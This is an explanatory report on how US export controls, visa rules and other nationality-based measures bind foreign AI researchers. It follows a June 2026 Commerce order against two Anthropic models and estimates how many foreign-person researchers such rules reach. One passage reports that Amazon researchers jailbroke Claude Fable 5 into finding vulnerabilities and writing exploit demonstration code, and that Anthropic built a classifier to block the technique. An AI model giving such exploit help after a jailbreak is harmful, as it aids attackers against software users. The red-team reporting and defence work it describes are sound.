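# How nationality-based security measures move AI safety and capabilities researchers between countries

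## How security rules sort researchers by nationality

Governments and companies sometimes protect sensitive research by limiting what people of certain nationalities may do, see or join. A nationality-based measure is a security rule or practice that, in law or in effect, burdens people differently depending on their citizenship or country of origin. Nuclear physicists and rocket engineers have faced such measures since the 1940s, and AI researchers increasingly do too. If a country restricts AI researchers by nationality, how many leave or stay away, what kind of researchers are they, and where do they go? The United States is the main case because most leading AI companies are there and recruit heavily abroad.

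Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their staff collect huge amounts of text and other data, design a neural network, and use many thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers (the weights) until it becomes useful. They then train it further to follow instructions, test it and release it. Much of this work involves unreleased models and private code, so a researcher without access to them can do little of the job.

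Capabilities researchers work mainly on improving models, for example by making them better at programming or cheaper to train. Safety researchers work mainly on making advanced AI behave as intended, or on testing, monitoring and interpreting it. A safety team might test whether a new model can be coaxed into explaining how to grow a pathogen before the company releases it. The two fields overlap. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers, the method that made chatbots saleable, owes much to safety research. Both kinds of researcher share offices and hold the same visas, and few security rules distinguish between them.

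### The kinds of measure

| Measure | Who decides | Whom it binds | What it does to a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bars and visa revocations | President, State Department, consular and border officers | Applicants abroad; visa holders, above all when they travel | Stops a move before it starts, or blocks the return from a trip |
| Criminal investigations aimed at one country's ties | Prosecutors and police, often with research funders | In law, anyone; in effect, people with family, funding or colleagues in that country | Interrupts work, costs legal fees, frightens colleagues |
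| Limits on access at work (deemed exports) | Commerce and State Departments | Foreign persons, depending on their country | Keeps someone off particular files or projects |
| Citizenship or clearance requirements | Governments as employers | Non-citizens, and some citizens with foreign ties | Closes public-sector posts |
| Companies' own hiring and access rules | Employers | Applicants and staff whom the company considers a risk | Costs a job offer, a project or a promotion |
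| Exit controls | The country of origin | Its own citizens, at home or on a visit | Prevents emigration and makes visits home risky |

Entry bars mostly affect people whom American employers don't yet know, especially students. US immigration law lets the president suspend the entry of a class of foreigners by proclamation, and officials can also refuse or revoke individual visas. A revocation can interrupt a project of someone who already has a job and a home in the United States, and who may learn of it while returning from a conference abroad.

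Criminal investigations can sort people by nationality even when no rule mentions it. Prosecutors who search for undisclosed ties to one country will mostly find people who come from there, as they did under the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022. Citizens and permanent residents are as exposed to such investigations as visa holders. The exposed group, meaning the researchers a measure would bind or frighten, can therefore be much larger than the number of visa holders.

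Exit controls, such as holding researchers' passports or requiring them to get permission before travelling, reduce the number who reach other countries. China has reportedly imposed such controls on some AI staff. The controls may also keep emigrants abroad, because those who visit home might be prevented from leaving again.

Governments restrict their own jobs most tightly. In the United States, Executive Order 11935 of 1976 reserves ordinary civil-service posts for citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions, and Executive Order 12968 of 1995 similarly limits access to classified information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, is part of that civil service. The Energy Department's national laboratories, which have tested AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, accept foreign scientists for unclassified work after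 a review that is stricter for some nationalities. Classified work there requires a clearance.

Citizens can also face scrutiny over their foreign ties. The Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that American officials assess people for clearances under guidelines called SEAD-4, whose factors include foreign influence and foreign preference. A naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai may therefore face questions that a colleague from Ohio does not. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to a civil service whose nationality rules admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and certain Europeans. An Indian researcher with the right to work in Britain can qualify as a Commonwealth citizen, but a Chinese researcher generally cannot qualify. Such requirements seldom push anyone out of a job they already hold. Their greater effect is to keep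 researchers displaced by other measures out of the public institutes, where a good deal of safety testing happens.

Companies add rules of their own. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) state that the export regulations do not govern hiring, but a firm can avoid paperwork by not hiring people who might need a licence. American law only partly prevents this. It forbids most employers to prefer citizens over recent permanent residents, refugees and asylees unless a law or government contract requires it, but gives people on temporary work visas no equivalent protection. A separate ban on national-origin discrimination makes it legally risky to openly reject, say, Chinese-born applicants, though an unstated reluctance to sponsor visas is much harder to challenge.

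### Deemed exports, step by step

Three departments run the American system of sanctions and export controls (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Treasury handles sanctions. The State Department controls weapons and weapons data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls civilian items with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules on deemed exports affect daily research most.

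Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has made an export. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) treat that export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a machine can count as a release. BIS justified this in older FAQs by saying that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor.

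For example, an American quantum-computing company might hire an engineer with Chinese citizenship in 2026 on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. Her job would require a file that explains how to make a controlled component.

Before a foreign researcher starts work, her employer must certify on the visa petition either that it needs no export licence for the technology she will see, or that it will get one before giving her access (Upadhyay, 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*). Criminal fines for breaking the export rules run up to $1 million per violation, and a wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

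The company then looks up the file's contents in the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive items, and checks whether sending them to China would require a licence. For quantum technology, the answer depends on her nationality and start date. As of June 2026, the *Regional stability* section of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, exempts staff whom a company already employed on September 6, 2024. It also exempts later hires from most countries, but not from China or the other countries in two restricted groups. A Chinese colleague who joined in August 2024 can therefore open the same file without a licence. *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains such exclusions as a way to avoid disrupting research already under way.

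The employer therefore applies to BIS for a licence for the researcher. BIS returns any application that lists more than one person. The employer uploads the researcher's passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing the technology and exactly what she will do with it, and a technology control plan, which contains the company's written rules on who may access controlled material. Her résumé must cover schools, jobs, publications and military service, and she has to explain every gap in it. BIS's stated policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised uses or users, and if the employer accepts the licence conditions.

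The employer must keep the researcher away from the file until BIS decides on the license application. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* explains that BIS can refer the case to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation, and that disagreements go to one interagency committee and then another. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time of 62 days for calendar year 2025, which is within a 90-day statutory benchmark and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. A critical letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in July 2026 compares the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and cites reports that officials were holding routine applications indefinitely. Exporters surveyed by CSIS described far longer waits than the official 2023 average, though semiconductor firms dominate the sample.

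These averages are only a rough guide to what the engineer faces, because they cover all export applications, about 30,500 in 2025, and most have nothing to do with employees. Few people would change country over two months away from the core of a project. An open-ended hold is more serious, because her right to stay depends on having a job worth sponsoring.

Supervision continues after approval. The researcher signs a statement that she understands the terms, and the licence is valid only while her visa and work permit are. Once a year her employer reports any change in her immigration status or employment. If she has left, the employer must give any reason it knows, including whether she is leaving the United States or joining another organisation. BIS therefore collects the kind of information that a study of departures would need, but only about people who needed licences.

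### How far the access rules reach into AI

If the same engineer had joined a frontier AI developer, she usually would not have needed a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. This exempts most university work from the controls. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and confined to niche products.

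Advanced chips are on the control list, yet since October 2022 American companies have been free to share the related technology with Chinese nationals on their US staff. The agencies that created this exemption reasoned that requiring licences would damage American companies' technological lead, and that the companies already had enough reason to protect their own secrets. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general criticised the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for having no programme to check whether the companies' safeguards worked. The inspector general did not object to the exemption itself, which relies on those safeguards.

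The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, with an exemption for permanent, regular employees of companies based in listed countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule, and it removed model weights from the list on November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Using a model on a company's server raises even less difficulty, because BIS has long held that remote use of hosted software is not an export if the user cannot download it and receives no code or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position for large-scale computing that serves companies based in China and other embargoed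 countries.

Just Security argues that some model outputs are controlled technology, and that testing an unreleased model's chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge could release controlled information to whoever runs the test. Where that information counts as weapons data, ITAR applies, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A developer may therefore have to exclude its Chinese staff from certain weapons-related evaluations altogether. Because those evaluations are safety work, a rule that doesn't mention AI safety can restrict safety researchers more than capabilities researchers.

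BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a named item, without changing the general rules, by sending it an is-informed letter. In June 2026 BIS used one to cover two Anthropic models and every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Foreign persons and foreign nationals

In everyday use, a foreign national is anyone who lacks the citizenship of the country they are in, including US permanent residents (green-card holders). Export law uses a narrower category. BIS defines a foreign person as an individual who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected individual such as a refugee or someone with asylum. The same definition makes "foreign national" a synonym wherever the export regulations use it, but the older FAQs use the phrase in its everyday sense and then list green-card holders as an exception. Under the present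 rules, green-card holders are treated the same either way. The two meanings would give different results under a new law or company policy that barred "foreign nationals" without defining the term, and the drafter's choice of words could then determine whether permanent residents on the staff were barred.

Once the engineer has a green card, deemed-export rules no longer apply to her, and her employer no longer needs the licence it worked for. She can read controlled files at a private company but can still be ineligible for an ordinary federal job involving similar work, and investigators can still take an interest in her. US law limits people born in any one country to about 7 percent of the green cards available each year, so researchers born in India and China tend to wait longest, often for many years, and remain foreign persons while they wait.

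The EAR and ITAR also differ in how they determine a researcher's nationality. The EAR uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so releasing controlled technology to an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain counts as an export to Britain. ITAR counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or now holds permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* (a guide for university staff) explains. An engineer who was born Chinese and later became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. This matters because the EAR lets companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence but, Just Security notes, offers nothing comparable for nationals of China. Some researchers therefore have a reason to settle in a third country for a while, since a Canadian passport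 would improve the engineer's position under the EAR and five more years in California on a work visa would not.

### Three ways a measure moves people

Displacement is the loss of a role because a rule forbids the access it needs, regardless of what the person would have chosen. One example is the Chinese evaluator whom ITAR bars from chemical-weapons testing. She may well stay in the country, on another team or at a university where her research needs no licence. If she loses her job and is on an H-1B, she has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor or another lawful status before she has to leave. Transferring to the London office may not solve the problem, because releasing controlled technology abroad to a citizen of a third country can also require a licence.

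A measure can also make staying less attractive without forbidding anything. Investigations mostly work this way, as do long waits and the suspicion that the next rule will be worse. The effect shows up as a higher departure rate, the share of a group that leaves the country in a year. Suppose 40 of 1,000 researchers normally leave each year, and 60 leave after a new measure. If nothing else pushed more people out, the measure explains at most 20 of the 60 departures. Even those 20 may be partly due to pull from other countries, such as a generous offer from Beijing or Zurich in the same year.

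Pipeline loss consists of researchers who would have come but never arrive. It is the hardest of the three losses to see, because nobody resigns and no employer files a report. When a student picks Toronto over Stanford, analysts have to infer the choice later from applications, visa counts and records of where graduates went. Entry bars and exit controls cause pipeline loss directly, and access rules can too, once students abroad hear that the interesting work may be closed to them.

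The categories overlap, so a careless count can include the same person twice. An engineer who loses her access in March and returns to her home country in June is both a displacement and a departure. The categories also differ in how quickly they take effect and how long they last. The June 2026 order displaced people within hours and BIS lifted it after 18 days, but a student who accepted a doctoral place in another country during that time will be there for years.

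## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the rules discussed since

Before June 2026 the US government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. It lasted only 18 days, but it is the closest thing so far to a trial of a nationality rule inside a frontier developer.

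### From the letter to the withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

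The Commerce Department's is-informed letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Newstimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that until further notice Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

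Accounts differ on whom the order covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, refers to "any foreign national", including the company's own employees. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the government wanted access limited to US citizens. The letter used the narrower legal term "foreign person", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, so employees with green cards could legally have kept their access.

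Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, so foreign staff lost access only to the two newest. A transfer abroad would not have helped them. DW, citing the New York Times, reports that the order could also stop Anthropic's employees in Canada or the United Kingdom from using the models.

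At its average pace in 2025, BIS would not have decided licence applications filed on June 12 until mid-August. Anthropic negotiated instead of applying, and its technical staff met officials almost daily.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the passage that lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, for their foreign national employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees". This exemption applied only to Mythos 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it. Fable 5 remained restricted. On the wording of the two letters, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 for the next four days, but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

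On June 30 Lutnick announced that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn" for both models, including for deemed exports (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter explained little. Bloomberg found no stated basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he had noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The accounts are compatible because one of the rules he cited addresses that risk. Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

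David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a fuller public account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated the jailbreak, and he described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, comes only from Albergotti's one unnamed source.

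Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. The company later tested other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, which makes the claim easier to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. However, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of a military-intelligence risk some factual basis.

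Officials worried about what outsiders might do with the models, and none of their reasons concerned the conduct of an Anthropic employee. The order applied to the staff through the deemed-export rule. A government can therefore restrict a company's foreign researchers without suspecting any of them, and perhaps without thinking much about them.

The order also hindered safety work. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. Testing a classifier normally means trying it on the model it protects. Anthropic's foreign staff could not lawfully use that model, Fable 5, without a licence until the last day. Anthropic has not published how many of its safeguards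 staff were foreign persons, so the extent of the hindrance is unknown.

Outside testers faced the same restriction. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but the June 12 letter made no exception for allied governments. In *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept allies from using the models for cyberdefence when they most needed them.

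### Why lawyers had not seen such an order before

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a particular company to get a licence when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

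Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter was new in its breadth. Section 744.22 deals with named countries, but the order applied to Britons and Canadians as strictly as to Russians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on such grounds "without precedent".

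The order also appeared to treat using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's long-held position on hosted software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that authority.

Harvard Law Review adds that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can work backwards from them to something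 like their source code. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, finds the legal framework plausible on its face and considers the facts about the jailbreak more uncertain.

These objections protect customers better than staff. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fall most clearly under export law because they are the technology itself. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights alone would hardly affect the public. It would restrict employees who are foreign persons and work with the weights. If Commerce rewrote the order to survive a court challenge, the legally safest version could therefore be the one that restricted researchers most.

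An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to block. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had meanwhile asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the statute requires, and whether other developers would receive similar letters (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, the Commerce Department can restrict a company's foreign staff overnight without consulting any other department.

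### Worry among staff, and no documented departures

Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, but the company has not said how many. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* describes employees debating why the government had acted and what that would mean for the company.

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported fears among Anthropic's competitors of a wider crackdown on foreign AI talent. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays The Information's reporting that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff over the weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He also said OpenAI was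 still trying to work out what the action meant for other developers.

According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Objections from the industry kept that idea out of the June 2 executive order on advanced AI, but ten days later Lutnick's letter imposed much the same restriction on Anthropic.

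Most of this evidence concerns executives. Kwon's message suggests that OpenAI's leaders expected their foreign staff to be anxious, or wanted them to know that the company was lobbying on their behalf. It does not show how many were thinking of leaving. Nobody appears to have documented a resignation or a move abroad caused by the order.

That absence is weak evidence that nationality rules are harmless, because 18 days is too short to observe migration. A researcher who decided to emigrate on June 13 would still have needed a job offer, a visa and a place to live, and would probably have had to give notice, which few people could do by the end of the month. Researchers also had reasons to wait. Officials and the company were meeting constantly, and both sides had signalled that they wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion,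 so employees who held stock had a strong financial reason to stay a little longer.

Even if researchers could move at once, too few would leave for an analyst to distinguish the order's effect from chance in one company's records. If 40 of 1,000 researchers leave the country in a normal year, about two leave in any 18-day period. Had the order doubled that rate while it lasted, about four would have left, but chance alone would produce four or more departures in roughly one such period out of seven.

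Fear is easier to detect than migration over so short a time, because it shows up in enquiries to immigration lawyers, replies to foreign recruiters and answers to surveys. Some of that fear may lead to migration much later. An engineer who stayed calm in June might accept an offer from Toronto the following spring, partly because she remembered the order. By then, visa policy, pay, family and other factors could also have influenced her.

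Where researchers worried by the order would go depends on how they understood it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and some observers saw the order as further punishment of the company. An employee who agreed could avoid the risk by moving to Google or OpenAI without leaving California. Only someone who expected the rule to spread to every American developer would gain much by leaving the country. Semafor argued that such a rule could make frontier models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop, given how many foreigners work on them. This probably overstates the legal effect, since companies could apply for licences, but a separate application for each foreign employee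 would still disrupt any large developer.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Since June 30, only the general deemed-export rules have governed foreign staff who work with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS could still issue a second letter despite the withdrawal of the June controls and the removal of model weights from the control list in November. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the export regulations, whether or not it is on the list, and Just Security notes that the June settlement covered only the two named models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, which would at least let companies and their employees anticipate a restriction.

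In an October 2026 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", as Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*. The warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth disclosing, but it doesn't prove that officials were planning anything. Companies list many remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

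Rahman also reports that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period for foreign workers who lose their jobs. This proposal doesn't mention AI, but it would make any future access rule harsher. A researcher who lost her job because she could no longer use the company's models would have little or no time to find another American employer, and many more displaced researchers would leave the country.

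## Counting the researchers a rule would touch

No frontier developer publishes how many of its researchers are foreign persons, and according to Just Security, company-level figures on foreign talent are not public. An analyst therefore has to start with a larger group and remove the people a given rule would not affect.

Suppose an American developer employs 3,000 people, of whom 1,000 do research. Perhaps 650 of the researchers grew up or studied abroad, and 300 of those have neither citizenship nor a green card. Of the 300, 130 are Chinese citizens, and 15 of the 130 have jobs that require direct access to model weights. About two-thirds of the company's researchers could then be counted as foreign, even if a new rule binds only 15 people.

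Which researchers to count depends on the measure. The June order against Anthropic applied to every foreign person, so the count would include all 300 foreign researchers. A ban on Chinese nationals handling weights would affect only 15. For criminal investigations, 300 is too low because they can frighten citizens too.

### From staff to researchers

Total headcount is a poor starting point for counting researchers because many employees sell or support products. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which suggests that researchers are a shrinking share of staff.

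A model's credits give a closer count of capabilities researchers. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom work in marketing, design or leadership. If the five largest American developers each had about 400 capabilities researchers in the United States, the total would be 2,000. The total could plausibly be 6,000, because one model's credits omit people who work on other projects and the companies have hired since. Both totals are assumptions, and better estimates would require the companies' help.

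Counts of the wider field set a loose upper limit. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the data firm Digital Science's figure of 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) covers the 25,677 people who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Carnegie examined more than 10,000 of them and found 34 percent working in the United States, which implies about 8,700 of the full group. These counts include professors and students who never see a frontier developer's code, and they can miss company researchers who don't publish.

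### What the 70 percent and the 38 percent measure

The most quoted figure for foreign talent is that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It comes from *Voices of Innovation* (2023), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET took the 100 US-affiliated researchers with the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. Removing duplicates left 217 people, at least 152 of whom were born or educated abroad. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from Britain and 9 from Taiwan.

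That group is very different from the staff of a frontier developer in 2026. About three-quarters had worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired by September 2022, when CSET checked. CSET thinks most of the foreign-origin researchers probably arrived before 2010, so they have had plenty of time to become citizens. The foreign-origin category also includes any American who took a degree abroad. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status, so the 70 percent does not measure the share that a rule on foreign persons would bind.

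The other common figure, 38 percent, comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank, sampled NeurIPS 2022 authors for the report. Some sources now apply the figure to researchers working at US institutions, others to all authors at a later conference.

ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), which gives the values from MacroPolo's charts, reports that 38 percent of the sampled researchers at US institutions in 2022 were of Chinese origin and 37 percent of American origin. These shares match MacroPolo's own text, which says the two groups together made up 75 percent. Among all the authors, wherever they worked, the Chinese share was 47 percent. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* is therefore correct to apply the 38 percent figure to researchers at American institutions.

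The other figure comes from a page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, "Version 3.0", on a website that presents itself as a MacroPolo archive. The page lists 38 percent of 4,622 authors at NeurIPS 2024 as educated in China, with 72 percent of that group working in the United States and only 11 percent in China. These numbers are hard to believe. Carnegie, which took over the project after MacroPolo closed in 2025, found that 57 percent of the 2025 authors had first degrees from China and that 69 percent of those worked in China. The Economist found 51 and 68 percent in a separate sample.

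Some of the page's figures may be older results that were mislabeled. It puts 59 percent of elite researchers at US institutions, which was the tracker's result for 2019. Its 11 percent figure matches the share of all authors who worked in China that year. Just Security repeated the 38 and 72 percent figures in 2026, so the error has already entered the debate about vetting foreign staff.

The 38 percent figure is also based on few people. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors. The margin of error is 7 points, and it is wider for subgroups. About 42 percent of the authors worked in the United States, so the 38 percent amounts to roughly 140 people in the sample with Chinese degrees.

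Newer samples give similar results. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that roughly 35 percent of those at American institutions had a first degree from China, about the same share as had one from the United States. Carnegie reports that the share with Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. That increase can't be added to MacroPolo's 38 percent because the two sources differ on 2022. Carnegie places 46 percent of that year's authors in the United States, while MacroPolo places 42 percent there. A range of 35 to 40 percent is about as precise as the evidence allows.

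Only partial counts exist for named developers. The Economist found that 15 percent of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and that seven were born in China. A longer leaked list described half of the lab's researchers as coming from China.

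The GPT-5 figure includes other staff, so it is probably too low for researchers alone. Meta's figure covers only a small group of star recruits. The conference figures may be too high for frontier developers. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion, while America's top researchers increasingly work at companies that keep their research secret.

### Why a first degree is a poor stand-in for citizenship

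MacroPolo's researchers looked up each author's universities and employer on LinkedIn and personal websites. They assigned authors to the country of their first degree and did not record citizenship, which few people post online. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) calls the country of first degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". At one point, MacroPolo's own summary mistakenly refers to researchers working outside their country of origin as foreign nationals.

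The proxy can miss Chinese researchers who took their first degree abroad. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core technical team for OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished school in Nanjing but took his first degree at Berkeley, so the tracker's method would count him as American. Chinese students who go to university in Toronto or London are likewise counted as Canadian or British.

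Counting researchers by the country of their first degree also includes many people whom a rule on foreign persons would not bind. A researcher who graduated from Tsinghua University in 2005 and became a US citizen in 2018 still counts as Chinese. Suppose 38 of 100 researchers at American institutions have Chinese first degrees, and half of those 38 now have green cards or US passports. That leaves 19 foreign persons. If the 100 also include three Chinese citizens with American first degrees, the total is 22, so the proxy would overstate the number by about 70 percent.

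The proxy therefore probably overcounts the researchers affected by a rule that depends on legal status. It may undercount those affected by a measure that works through suspicion, because a naturalised graduate of Tsinghua and a Berkeley graduate from Nanjing may both feel threatened, but the proxy counts only the Tsinghua graduate.

### Status, country and access

American AI developers could easily count their researchers who are neither citizens nor green card holders. Employers must record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or otherwise authorized to work, so every developer already has most of the data it needs. Outsiders have to rely on visa data.

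Rahman reports that the government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) counts certified applications, an early step in the process. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, these rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI. Both companies are clearly hiring more foreign staff, but the figures don't separate researchers from other employees. They also exclude recent graduates working on student visas and people on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability, a common route for prominent scientists. The data are almost useless for counting AI researchers at a large company like Meta, which had about 6,300 H-1B approvals in 2025, most of them presumably for workers who had nothing to do with frontier AI.

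The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by American universities. This figure is based on actual citizenship but covers only new graduates. Across all fields, about 76 percent of doctorate recipients on temporary visas in 2024 intended to stay in the United States, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*.

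Many then join the green-card queue. CSET reports that a Chinese professional in a common category for people with advanced degrees waited about four years. Indian applicants whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. Some leading researchers qualify for faster categories. Frontier developers also employ many people in their twenties and thirties, who have had less time to get through the queue than CSET's late-career professors.

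If 40 to 60 percent of the researchers of foreign origin still lack permanent status, foreign persons make up about 25 to 40 percent of all capabilities researchers at the developers. The assumed 40 to 60 percent range is the weakest part of the calculation, and a disclosure by one large company would improve it a great deal.

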